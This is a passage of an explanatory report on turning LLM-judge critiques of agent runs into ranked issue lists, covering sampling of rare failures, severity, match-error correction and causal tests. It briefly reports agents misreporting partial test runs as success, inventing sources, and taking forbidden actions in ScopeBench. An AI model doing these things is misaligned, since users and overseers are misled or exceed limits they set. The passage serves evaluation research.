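Matching is also a way to look for duplicates, since two issues that nearly always occur in the same runs may describe one failure. A developer can check this in CLEAR's dashboard by selecting the responses with one issue and seeing how the frequencies of the others change.

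The result needs a sensible baseline, because poor responses often have several unrelated problems. Take the two TechQA issues at 36.3% and 31.2%. If they were unrelated among the 48.1% of responses with any issue, the share of all responses with both would be about

0.363 × 0.312 / 0.481 = 23.5%

The published figures show only that the overlap is at least 19.4%, which doesn't prove duplication. The similar wording is better evidence. An overlap close to the maximum of 31.2% would considerably strengthen the case for duplication.

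It also helps to calculate what share of each issue's runs the other issue matches. If "returns outdated sources" matches 60 runs and "cites superseded standards" matches 20, all among those 60, the second issue is probably a special case of the first and could go below it in a hierarchy. If both match nearly the same 60 runs, they are candidates for merging.

Two issues that often occur together might also be a cause and its effect. For example, "leaves the year out of the query" and "returns outdated sources" could occur together in 45 runs, while another 15 runs have outdated sources despite a correct query. Merging the two issues would hide those 15 runs, which need a different fix. Reading the critiques that match only one of the issues is a quick way to find such cases.

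This check fails when the method allows only one issue per critique, because critiques that fit two duplicate issues are then split between them, and the duplicates may seldom occur together. The developer could rerun the matching on a sample and allow several issues per critique.

Comparing the evidence quoted for each issue can reveal duplicates with quite different names. In one AdaMAST diagnosis of a system for solving olympiad problems, the output "Please provide the problem statement" appears as evidence for two issues, one about a lack of progress and one about not following instructions. A third issue is that the checkers ask for the problem statement instead of solving the problem. All three may come from one fault, so a developer should first check whether the problem text reached every agent.

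## Rare but serious failures

A failure that happens only once or twice may never reach the finished list of issues, because most of the steps between the critiques and the list are more likely to keep failures that happen often. Suppose the writer in the report-writing system invents a source in two of the 200 runs, and the judge mentions it both times. The developer would want to know, since one fabricated citation can do more harm than dozens of slightly old ones.

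### Missing from the sample

CLEAR writes its issues from no more than 150 critiques. If a share p of all critiques mention a failure, the chance that a random sample of n critiques contains none of them is

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of critiques that mention the failure | Chance that 150 contain none | Chance that 150 contain fewer than two |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 22% | 56% |
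| 0.5% | 47% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 99% |

The last column matters because CLEAR prompts the model for *recurring* issues, and a model that follows the prompt strictly will leave out a failure it sees only once. If a fraction p of critiques describe a failure, a sample needs roughly 3/p critiques for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. That is 600 critiques when p is 0.5% and 3,000 when p is 0.1%.

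The separate node pools that Yehudai and colleagues use in Agentic CLEAR make a large difference here. Say 600 step critiques have imperfect scores: 300 about the searcher, 180 about the writer and 120 about the planner. If they all go into one pool, a sample of 150 leaves out 450. The chance that it leaves out both critiques about invented sources is

(450/600) × (449/599) = 56%

In the writer's own pool, the sample leaves out only 30 critiques, and the chance falls to

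(30/180) × (29/179) = 3%

The chance that the sample contains both critiques, so that the failure recurs, rises from 6% to 69%.

Node pools help busy nodes less. If the searcher had made both mistakes, its pool of 300 would still lose them 25% of the time. Node pools can also hide a failure that several nodes share. If the planner and the writer each expose a user's personal details once, each pool contains only one case, so the failure doesn't appear as recurring in either.

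Reading every critique easily avoids the sampling problem. CLEAR already makes about 1,200 calls to summarise and match 600 critiques, and reading them in four batches of 150 would add only a few calls. But there is a 75% chance that the two critiques about invented sources would land in different batches, where each would look like a one-off. The prompt would also need an instruction to report serious failures that appear only once.

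### Dropped after the sample

Some methods deliberately exclude one-off failures. *ProbeLLM* defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern and looks for common ones. Pitre and colleagues instructed a model not to keep tiny one-off labels when it consolidated the issues it had proposed. One of their quality measures also counts an issue as relevant only if it covers at least 5% of the collection, or about 160 of their 3,211 failed runs, so deleting rarer issues would improve the list's score.

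These rules make sense for a taxonomy of common failures, but they are a poor choice for a developer who also wants to find rare, dangerous ones.

A limit on the number of issues has a similar effect. CLEAR allows at most 15, sorted by frequency. Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST to guide a program that redesigns agent systems, and gave the program only the five to seven most frequent issues. Across five of their runs, the most common fifth of issues made up about 60% to 80% of all detections. On a list of 25 issues, the top five would therefore cover most detections, but the other twenty issues would be left out.

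That may not matter if the aim is to raise average performance. In one test, AdaMAST's issues helped a program choose the best of five attempts at each command-line task. The program chose correctly 73.0% of the time whether it used all 44 issues or only five. The program also used general signs of trouble, such as the number of errors, which may have made the longer list redundant. An average over 89 tasks would barely change if the shorter list omitted a failure that affected one of them.

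Density clustering leaves rare failures among the noise. If a cluster needs at least five members, three critiques about invented sources can't form one. In *ProbeLLM*'s results, noise made up 32% to 51% of the failures, depending on the model under test, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods. *ProbeLLM* reasonably treats a low noise rate as a sign of cleaner results, but a developer who reads only the clusters would still miss roughly a third to a half of the failures.

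Methods that put every item in a group can instead merge a serious failure into a broad, less alarming issue. Pitre and colleagues found "weak, fabricated, or unsupported evidence grounding" in 567 failed runs. This label covers both inventing a source and relying on a weak one, so the count doesn't show how often agents invented sources.

A failure that first appears after the list is finished can disappear in the same way. In the simplest version of Taxi, Dar's tool for grouping steps, each new step joins the nearest existing cluster, even if it resembles no earlier step. Another version uses a decision model that can return "none of these", so the step can be inspected later.

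### How many runs reveal the rarest issues

Pitre and colleagues tested how quickly the issues on their finished list appear as the number of runs grows. They drew ten random samples at each size and counted how many of the 26 specific issues occurred at least once. (Their main text counts 24 specific issues, but the published definitions include 26.) The last column applies the sampling formula to their published count for each issue:

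| Failed runs sampled | Issues found | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| 200 | 91.9% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Fifty runs were also enough to find all six broad headings and all eleven of the narrowest issues. The narrowest issues appeared quickly because the researchers made them by splitting only the largest issues.

The close match with the formula shows that the test measures how common each issue is. The test used an existing list, and the researchers had already assigned its issues to the runs. A model that had to write the list from 50 runs would probably find fewer issues, because it would have to recognise some of them from a single example. The test also cannot count failures that the method missed in all 3,211 runs.

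The issues that took longest to appear were extremely rare. Agents refused to revise their positions in five runs and misread a tool result or other evidence in 14. Sycophancy, where an agent defers to others instead of judging a claim for itself, appeared in one run. That label probably remained despite the rule against one-off labels because the model proposed it early, before anyone had counted how often it occurred.

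A developer with 200 failed runs of the same kind could expect to see all but about two of the 26 issues, which is good coverage for planning ordinary repairs. But the developer would have only a 28% chance of seeing any case of agents refusing to revise. Coverage of 92% would be inadequate if a missing issue exposed customers' data.

### Minority views in summaries

Even when a rare complaint reaches the model, the summary may omit it. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) offers some indirect evidence from research on summarising opinions. It tested five language models on sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews. In a third of the sets, the two sides were equally common. In the rest, about three quarters of the texts were on one side.

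In one set of results, a plain request for a summary produced an unfair one 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. The measure compares each side's share of the summary with its share of the original texts. Asking the models to count the texts on each side first made four of the five slightly worse. When the prompt also told the model to be fair, counting reduced the rate of unfair summaries by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

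These averages don't show which side was underrepresented, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The minority was also two of eight reviews, or 25%, which is much more common than a rare failure would be. Still, the results suggest that asking for balance may not preserve an uncommon complaint.

Even a perfectly proportional summary would give rare but serious failures almost no space. If two of 600 critiques were about invented sources, they would get a third of one percent of the text. Proportional coverage is right for a summary of opinions, but an issue list should sometimes give a single case more space than its frequency would justify.

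### Frequency and severity

CLEAR's dashboard lists issues by frequency, and Yehudai and colleagues suggest that this also helps users understand how severe the issues are. But some people who tried CLEAR had trouble telling which errors were most critical, and users asked for severity labels. Yehudai and colleagues left severity scoring to future work.

Cemri and colleagues' data show how far frequency and severity can diverge. They had a judge assess 150 sessions in which a coding agent tried to fix software bugs. The agent failed to fix the bug in 34% of all sessions, which gives the expected figures in this table:

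| Issue | Sessions | Bug not fixed | Expected at the 34% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran only some tests and reported overall success | 61 | 25 (41%) | 21 |
| Changed unrelated parts of the program | 12 | 11 (92%) | 4 |

Sessions with the common issue failed only slightly more often than average. The rarer issue occurred about a fifth as often, but its sessions had seven more failures than expected, compared with four for the common issue. Because the rarer issue occurred in only twelve sessions, the true failure rate for such sessions could plausibly be as low as about 60%. A failed bug fix is also only one kind of harm. Misreporting the test results may be worse for a user who relies on the report.

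Severity weights can also reveal a change that counts don't show. Over 92 rounds of redesigning a system for solving olympiad problems, the number of firings per round stayed about the same, but the total weighted by severity fell by 23% because some failures had stopped and those that remained had lower weights on average.

### Who should score severity

Someone has to choose those weights. The judge that writes a critique has read the step or run, but it may lack information about how much the failure would harm the user. The judges in Advani's study tended to rate honest failures as worse than false successes, so they might also give the less serious failure the higher severity score. The model that writes the list is even less equipped to choose the weights, because it is given only a short summary of the critique.

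The developer knows the most about the consequences but can't read everything. The developer could reasonably define a few severity levels, have the judge apply them, and check every case at the highest level. The definitions should describe consequences, such as "could lead a reader to rely on something false", because a judge may interpret a bare label like "critical" differently from one run to the next.

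Multiplying severity by frequency can still rank a rare, serious failure below a common, minor one. Suppose outdated sources affect 70 runs and have a weight of 1, while invented sources affect two runs and have a weight of 10. The products are 70 and 20, so outdated sources rank first. Invented sources would need a weight above 35 to rank first, and the traces don't show whether 35 is right. Sorting by severity first, and by frequency within each severity level, avoids the need for exact weights. Some commercial tools, including LangSmith Engine, rank issues by severity.

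### Checking for named violations

If a developer can name a failure in advance, a judge can check every run for it and can find it even if it happens only once. Two recent projects work this way.

*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect the limits of a task when breaking them would help. Each test contains a flag, a piece of text that the agent can obtain only through a forbidden action. An automatic check of the agents' final work found 227 violations, and a judge that read the traces found another 331. In 46 of those 331, the flag appeared in a tool's output but the agent didn't submit it, which proves that the agent took the forbidden action. The evidence for the other 285 is weaker because it depends on the judge's reading.

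Violations were common in *ScopeBench* because the tests were meant to tempt the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the limits in 54 of 180 runs. But the method doesn't depend on that rate, because the judge checks each run separately for a violation that somebody has already described.

*Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, a tool that automatically extracts rules from an agent's prompts and system instructions, then checks the traces for violations. A single violation is enough to report. The tool can miss failures that no instruction covers. For example, if the writer's prompt doesn't mention real sources, AgentPex may have no rule against invented ones.

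Aggregation can help fill this gap by suggesting new rules. In Taxi, a developer who has understood one failure can turn it into a lasting check, either a text search or a yes-or-no question for a decision model. The check runs on later traces and reports the failure even if it recurs only once. Taxi can also produce regular reports on surprising behaviour in the newest runs, which is useful for failures nobody has thought to name.

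### Keeping the critiques that don't fit

After matching, some critiques will contain a complaint that fits no issue on the list. These critiques are a good place to look for rare failures, but a tool has to separate them from critiques that contain no complaint.

CLEAR's results suggest that this doesn't always happen. In a comparison of three aggregators on technical support questions, key point analysis put 4.5% of answers under "No Issues Detected", Llama 3.3 70B put 8.3% there, and GPT-4o put 18.5%. At least 14% of answers therefore had an issue according to key point analysis but none according to GPT-4o. Key point analysis may have assigned issues too freely, but "No Issues Detected" still doesn't necessarily mean that the judge had no complaint.

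Suppose the writer has 180 imperfect critiques and matching assigns 165 of them to issues. The developer can read the other 15 in a few minutes. With thousands of leftovers, clustering them would help, as Pitre and colleagues did, as long as single items stay visible. But reading the leftovers won't reveal a serious failure that matching has assigned to a broad issue, so the developer should also read a few critiques from each of the broadest issues.

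A *stratified sample*, which takes a set number of critiques from each of several groups, helps at an earlier stage. Manglik, Chatrath and Xue point out in *Insights Generator* that some bugs occur only under particular conditions and become visible only across many runs. Suppose the writer invents sources only for medical requests, which account for 40 of the 600 critiques in the combined pool. A random sample of 150 would include about ten of the 40. If the developer reserves 30 places for medical requests, the chance of missing both invented sources falls from 56% to about 6%, and the other requests get 120 places instead of about 140.

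How much stratifying helps depends on the choice of groups. Grouping the same critiques by request length might not bring more cases of invented sources into the sample. Stratified samples also distort frequencies, since medical requests would now fill a fifth of the sample, so the developer should still take prevalence figures from matching issues against the whole pool.

A separate list for the most serious cases is simpler than any change to sampling. It would include every critique at the highest severity level, even if the failure happened only once, with a link to the run. The main list would still cover common problems, and nobody would have to decide whether to list two invented sources instead of 20 badly formatted tables.

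### Estimating what remains unseen

A developer can also estimate how much a set of critiques has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published after wartime work with Alan Turing, uses the number of issues seen exactly once:

chance that the next observation is a new issue ≈ f₁ / n

The ratio f₁/n estimates the chance that the next critique will contain an issue not yet on the list, where f₁ is the number of issues seen once and n is the total number of observations. Suppose 40 critiques each express one issue. Four issues occur 15, 10, 7 and 4 times, and four more occur once each. The estimate is then 4/40, or about 10%.

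For 36 of the 40 critiques, the issue also appears in at least one other critique. The issues in the remaining four appear only once, so each would have been new to someone who had read the other 39 critiques.

Cemri and colleagues' 150 coding sessions had 135 firings, and five issues fired exactly once. The estimated share of further firings that would come from new issues is therefore 5/135, or about 4%, which would mean roughly five such firings in another 150 similar sessions. They could come from any of the 16 issues, out of 32 on the list, that had not fired at all.

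The estimate measures the share of future observations that will show issues not yet seen, not the number of those issues or the harm they could do. That 4% could be harmless formatting errors, or it could include a deleted database.

It also depends heavily on how finely the list divides failures. On ProbeAgent's 961 failures, raising the margin that each group must meet from 0.05 to 0.20 would raise the estimate from 40% to 65%, although the agents had done nothing different. (Those failures came from a targeted search, so neither figure would predict ordinary use.)

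The counts have to come from before the method discards one-off issues, because discarding them removes most of the information that the estimate needs. Pitre and colleagues' finished list, made after one-offs were discarded, has 15,087 assignments of issues to evidence, and sycophancy is the only issue assigned just once. The formula would put the chance of a new issue below 0.01% for that list, but 6.6% of the errors that annotators described without seeing the list fitted none of its specific issues.

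### Are single cases mostly judge errors?

A developer has good reason to ignore single cases. In the Counsel study, expert annotators rejected a quarter of the judges' critiques, and a random mistake is more likely than a real failure to be unlike anything else in the pool. If 60 of the 600 critiques were one-offs and 45 of those were wrong, a separate list of all 60 would mostly waste the developer's time.

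The developer needs to check only the cases that would be serious if true. If there are 12 and each takes five minutes, the work takes an hour. Finding even one invented source would probably justify that time. The list should mark each case as unconfirmed until somebody has checked it.

Requiring a failure to recur also does little to filter out judge errors, because judges repeat their mistakes. A developer can easily check even a single report of an invented source by looking the source up.

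Rerunning the same request can help when the trace is inconclusive. If the failure returns, the developer has a second case to study. If it doesn't, the first case may still have been real, because a failure that occurs in 10% of attempts won't appear in any of ten repeats 35% of the time.

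## How often an issue occurs and whether it causes failure

Suppose the searcher's list in the report-writing system includes "repeats an earlier search", and matching links this issue to 120 of the searcher's 800 critiques, or 15%. That figure measures only how often critiques mention repeated searches. It doesn't measure how often the searcher repeats one, because many of the 120 critiques may be wrong. It also doesn't measure how many reports fail because of repeated searches, since a repeated search may do no harm.

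### Steps, runs and requests

The 120 critiques come from 40 of the 200 runs, so the issue appears in 15% of searcher steps and 20% of runs. Each repeat wastes one search, so the share of steps is more useful for estimating expense. The share of runs is a better guide to how many users the problem affects, because each run produces one report.

The share of runs with an issue also depends on run length. If an agent repeats 5% of its searches at random, 19% of runs with four searches will contain a repeat, compared with 79% of runs with thirty. A new version that searches more will therefore look worse by this measure even if it repeats the same share of its searches.

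Steps from the same run are not independent, because they share a request, a plan and often a history. If the planner writes four overlapping questions, the searcher may send nearly the same query for each, which produces three repeats in one run. Suppose this happened in all 40 affected runs. Treating the 800 steps as independent would give a 95% interval of 12.5% to 17.5% for the share of steps. Accounting for how steps are grouped into runs widens the interval to between 10.8% and 19.2%, so the 800 steps contain about as much information as 283 independent ones.

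A developer can get the wider interval by resampling whole runs. A program draws 200 runs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share of steps with the issue. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses this method to evaluate ways of scoring agents' steps.

If the developer runs each request several times, runs of the same request will also resemble each other. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between requests. When it is close to 1, another run of the same request adds almost no information, and the developer would learn more from a new request. Because runs of the same request are related, the resampling should draw whole requests, each with all its runs.

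### Correcting for wrong matches

The observed share p mixes correct matches with false ones. Let π be the true share of steps with the issue. The *sensitivity* s is the share of those steps that the method links to the issue, and the *false-positive rate* f is the share of the other steps that it links to the issue by mistake. Then

p = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

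Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above, for a failure rate.

If the observed share is 15%, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, the true share is

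(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 8.3%

About 67 of the 800 steps would then really repeat a search. The method finds 47 of them and wrongly flags 73 of the other 733 steps. So 61% of the 120 matches are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 10%, because far more steps don't repeat a search than do.

The two rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled. If those people read critiques and decide whether each one expresses the issue, the rates measure only how accurately critiques are matched to the issue, and the corrected figure is the share of critiques that really mention repeated searches. If they read the steps themselves, the rates also include the judge's mistakes, and the corrected figure is the share of steps that really repeat a search. Each issue needs its own pair of rates because a judge detects some failures much more easily than others.

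A small sample of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues estimate the variance of the corrected share as

Var(π) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of steps in the pool, m₀ is the number of labelled steps without the issue and m₁ is the number with it. Suppose the developer has labelled 100 steps without repeats and 30 with them. After an adjustment for the similarity of steps within a run, the 95% interval for the 8.3% goes from 0 to about 20%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so further labels should mainly go to steps without the issue. In a pool of 800, though, the developer would soon have read most of the steps, which would make the correction unnecessary.

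The correction makes more sense for large collections. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a task much like matching, in which GPT-5.4 decides whether comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper are similar. People labelled 164 pairs of comments, 70 of them as similar. The model identified 61 of those 70 and wrongly classified 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs, and resampled whole papers to get the intervals.

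### When the correction fails

The formula can give impossible answers. If the observed share were 6% and the false-positive rate 10%, the corrected share would be about −7%. A negative result usually means that false matches could account for the whole count, or that the estimated false-positive rate is too high.

The formula scales up the observed share, so it can't correct a share of zero. The automated check that Zhang and colleagues studied failed none of the conversations in one batch, even though the batch contained defects. For a check that reported defects in 10% of cases, they calculated a true share of 29% to 56%. They treat this as a rough illustration because their sensitivity figure was the share of recurring problems found, while the formula needs the share of individual defective turns found.

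The developer can also correct the count by checking some of the 120 matches and some of the 680 steps without a match. If 39% of the checked matches are right and 3% of the other checked steps contain a missed repeat, the total is about 0.39 × 120 + 0.03 × 680, or 67. This method is simpler, but both percentages change when repeats become more or less common, so the developer would need new labels after each repair. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on sensitivity and the false positive rate stays unbiased after such a change, provided those two rates stay the same.

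That condition can easily fail. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested a judge on answers to biology questions from two small models. The difference s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. A value near zero means the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and dividing by it greatly magnifies any error. Using the same rates for both models reversed one comparison, making the better model appear worse with high apparent confidence. A new version of the searcher that explained each query might similarly make its repeats look more reasonable to the judge. The developer should therefore label some steps from both versions before comparing them.

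### Errors in successful runs

Even an accurate count doesn't show that an issue causes failures. A next step is to check whether the issue is more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

Pitre and colleagues did this for their debates between agents. They took 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and had a language model list any errors it could support with a quotation. The model didn't know the outcome and could return an empty list. It found at least one error in 91.2% of these successful debates, with an average of 2.4. The table compares them with failed debates from the same six datasets:

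| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Recovery from errors | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

If half of all debates failed, a debate with a reasoning error would have a 50% chance of failing, the same as any other. A debate with persistent wrong framing, where agents keep a mistaken interpretation after being corrected, would have an 88% chance. A developer who ranked the errors only by their frequency in failed debates would miss this difference.

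A serious weakness of the comparison is that the prompt for the failed debates assumed something had gone wrong, which probably led the model to look harder for certain errors. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

Another test in the same paper also casts doubt on some of those. It used 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. One model labelled all 304 debates without seeing the outcomes. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates, so it may be a much weaker sign of failure than the table suggests. But this test used a stricter definition and favoured longer debates, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between 20% and 71% comes from the labelling.

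The test didn't include persistent wrong framing. That label also nearly describes the outcome, because an agent that keeps a wrong interpretation until the end will rarely give the right answer.

### Repetition on ITBench

Sebin and colleagues made a similar comparison for the IT operations agents on ITBench, using the categories in MAST. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained step repetition, which MAST counts as a failure mode. The agents had good reason to repeat steps, just as an engineer who has repaired a server may check the same measurement several times to see whether the repair is working. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps less often in its failed runs, perhaps because it sometimes stopped investigating too early.

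Yehudai and colleagues found unnecessary repeated calls among the most widespread issues on Agentic CLEAR's lists. Some of those calls may have been wasteful, but banning all repetition could make an agent like Gemini-3-Flash worse. Harmless repeats still cost money and take time, so it may be worth reducing them in a system that already gives good answers.

Incorrect verification looked more harmful. Sebin and colleagues report that it increased by 52% in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs compared with its successful ones, though it's unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. The agent often found the right signals and then declared success without checking them against the system's actual state.

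Their division of failure modes into fatal and harmless is less reliable than these examples. They call incorrect verification fatal in one part of the article and recoverable in another, and do the same with mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions. Both descriptions can be partly true, because an error can be common in successful runs and even more common in failed ones. An issue list would therefore be more useful if it showed how often each error occurs in successful and in failed runs, instead of a single label. The number of runs behind each rate matters too. Kimi-K2 found only 28.6% of the root causes on average over 105 runs, so few of its runs may have counted as successes.

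### Hard requests

An issue can also be more common in failed runs because hard tasks make both the issue and failure more likely. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% for two of the agents tested. This doesn't show that agents fail because they run for too long, since harder tasks could lead to both longer runs and more failures.

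*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but its failures were mostly on harder tasks. Among different agents' runs on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. The apparent effect of an issue can therefore depend on which runs the developer compares. The same-task result doesn't prove that longer runs are better, since stronger agents may spend more time testing their work.

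The same thing could happen with repeated searches. Suppose half of the 200 requests are easy and half are hard:

| Requests | Runs with repeats that failed | Runs without repeats that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Hard | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| All | 16 of 40 (40%) | 44 of 160 (28%) |

Runs in which the searcher repeats itself fail more often overall, but within hard requests and within easy ones, they fail at the same rate as other runs. The searcher repeats itself more on hard requests, and reports on those requests often fail for other reasons.

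Comparing failed and successful runs of the same request avoids this problem. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with an agent that tried two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gets an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every run of a task the same score. In the larger collections they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the overall AUC were between runs from different tasks or different models.

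A request is useful for this comparison only if some of its runs succeed and others fail. If a request succeeds with probability q, the chance that r runs include both outcomes is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time, five independent runs have a 67% chance of including both a success and a failure. In practice, many tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and only 22% to 28% of the combinations of model and task in three collections had both outcomes.

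Even then, the searcher might repeat a query because the earlier results were useless, in which case the repeats would be a symptom of a run that was already failing. Checking which came first can help rule this out. Pitre and colleagues found that after premature consensus, agents ignored a tool result in 11.6% of cases, 2.79 times the rate at the same stage of debates without premature consensus. This makes it more plausible that agreeing early leads agents to ignore tool results, but a confusing question could cause both errors.

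### Testing whether a failure recurs

ProbeAgent uses experiments to test its explanations of failures. Huang and colleagues ran the same agent, usually three times, on each of several new tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed other details. A model then judged whether the original error had returned.

An error that returned in any attempt counted once for that task. Huang and colleagues classed it as agent behaviour if they had tested at least three new tasks and it returned in at least two thirds of them. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out:

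| Result | Explanations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recurred in no new task | 48 | 40.3% |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| Recurred in at least two thirds (agent behaviour) | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three new tasks tested | 25 | 21.0% |

Many convincing explanations of a single run therefore failed to predict what the agent would do on a similar task. A developer who changed the prompt after reading one critique might have been fixing a problem that rarely recurred.

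The 48 explanations that never recurred aren't necessarily wrong, since an infrequent error can easily fail to appear in nine attempts. The criterion for agent behaviour can also be lenient, because a task counts if the error returns in at least one of three attempts. An error with a 30% chance of appearing in each attempt would meet the criterion across three tasks about 73% of the time.

The tests can show that an agent repeats an error in other tasks with the same trigger. They don't show that the trigger causes the error, because the study had no matching tasks without it. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the searcher omits the year when a request says "current", and the error returns in three new requests with that word. The developer would also need to try requests that state the year instead. If the searcher omits the year there too, the word "current" is not the cause.

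The tests also don't show that the error made the run fail. An agent might repeat the same search in every new task but fail each one because it misread the results. To find out whether an error causes failure, someone has to remove it and see whether the outcome changes.

### Repairing and rerunning

*DoVer* (2025) turns a suspected cause of a failure into an edit at a particular step and replays the run from there. It compares the new run with the original on both task success and a measure of progress.

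A successful replay could still be luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. When they started these tasks again without any repair, allowing up to three attempts, 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of those failed at least once. Someone who reruns only the failures will therefore see improvements that the repair didn't cause, and will miss any damage it does to runs that used to succeed.

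To reduce the role of chance, the researchers replayed each recorded run exactly up to a chosen step and intervened there. Intervening once at a step that showed signs of trouble, with instructions suited to the problem, repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening at a random step without that guidance repaired 3.73%. The gap is too large for replaying alone to explain, but the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of step and the instructions each contributed, because both differed.

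The final answer can also improve while the fault remains. In one task, the agents had to calculate how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages they retrieved lacked the data. In a rerun, they gave the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns. A developer looking only at the score would have concluded that the fault was fixed. It is safer to check both that the run succeeded and that the issue has disappeared.

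When runs have several issues, removing one may help only if another is also gone. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) therefore adds errors to problems that a model solved and removes them from problems it failed. It tries different combinations and averages each error's effect over them, which gives the error's *Shapley value*. Suppose 80% of reports succeed with neither of two issues, 60% with outdated sources alone, 70% with a missing table alone and 55% with both. Outdated sources lower the success rate by 20 percentage points when they are the only issue and by 15 when the table is also missing, so their Shapley value is the average, a loss of 17.5 points. The missing table's value is a loss of 7.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 25-point drop. Yang tested the method on reasoning problems with a single model. An agent with 15 issues would have 32,768 combinations, so a developer could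 realistically test only a few issues this way.

For a single issue, the developer can run the original and the repaired system on the same requests, including those that succeeded before. The gain may be hard to detect. If an issue affects 8% of runs and causes half of them to fail, removing it would raise the success rate by only four percentage points, for example from 70% to 74%. The developer would need about 2,000 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With only 200 runs of each, the developer could probably see that the issue had become rarer, but not whether more reports succeeded.

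## Tests of issue lists against human judgment and in use

Testing a single repair can take thousands of runs, so few developers could test a whole list of issues that way. Comparing the list with what people found when reading the same traces takes far fewer resources.

### The TRAIL traces

Two of these comparisons use the expert-labeled traces from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier. The four engineers who labeled them read 148 traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and marked 841 errors. For each error, they recorded the category, the step, a quotation as evidence, and the impact (low, medium or high).

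Both comparisons use only the 117 traces from GAIA, the set of research questions. The agent was Open Deep Research. It ran on o3-mini according to Deshpande and colleagues, but on o3 according to the Agentic CLEAR paper.

Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the 841 errors, and many of these did little harm. Execution errors, such as a failed call to an outside service, are rare but can ruin a run. A method could therefore find a large share of the errors and still miss the ones a developer most needs to know about.

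The traces are also hard to read, and the GAIA ones average about 287,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025, scored 18% on the GAIA traces for joint accuracy, which requires getting both the category and the step right. Current models would probably do better.

### Agentic CLEAR's issues and the expert labels

Yehudai and colleagues ran Agentic CLEAR on the 117 traces without showing it TRAIL's categories. It produced 15 system-level issues with GPT-5 as the judge and 12 with OSS-120B. To compare these with the expert labels, they had Claude Opus 4.6 match each issue fully or partially to TRAIL's categories, then checked the matches by hand. If Agentic CLEAR had linked a trace to an issue, they counted the trace as having the categories matched to that issue.

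They left out TRAIL's eight execution categories, because Agentic CLEAR assesses reasoning and planning. The other twelve cover 94% of the expert labels.

The scores are *F1* scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of labels the method assigned correctly, FP is the number it assigned wrongly, and FN is the number it missed. *Micro-F1* applies the formula to the total counts across all categories, so common categories dominate it. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

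Suppose people found formatting errors in 80 of 100 traces and invented tool results in 10. A program that marks every trace as having a formatting error, without reading any of them, gets 80 labels right, adds 20 wrong ones and misses all 10 for invented results. Its micro-F1 is high, at 160/190 or 0.84, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for formatting errors and 0 for invented results.

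Yehudai and colleagues included a similar program, which always guesses the four most common categories, and another that guesses at random in proportion to how common each category is.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
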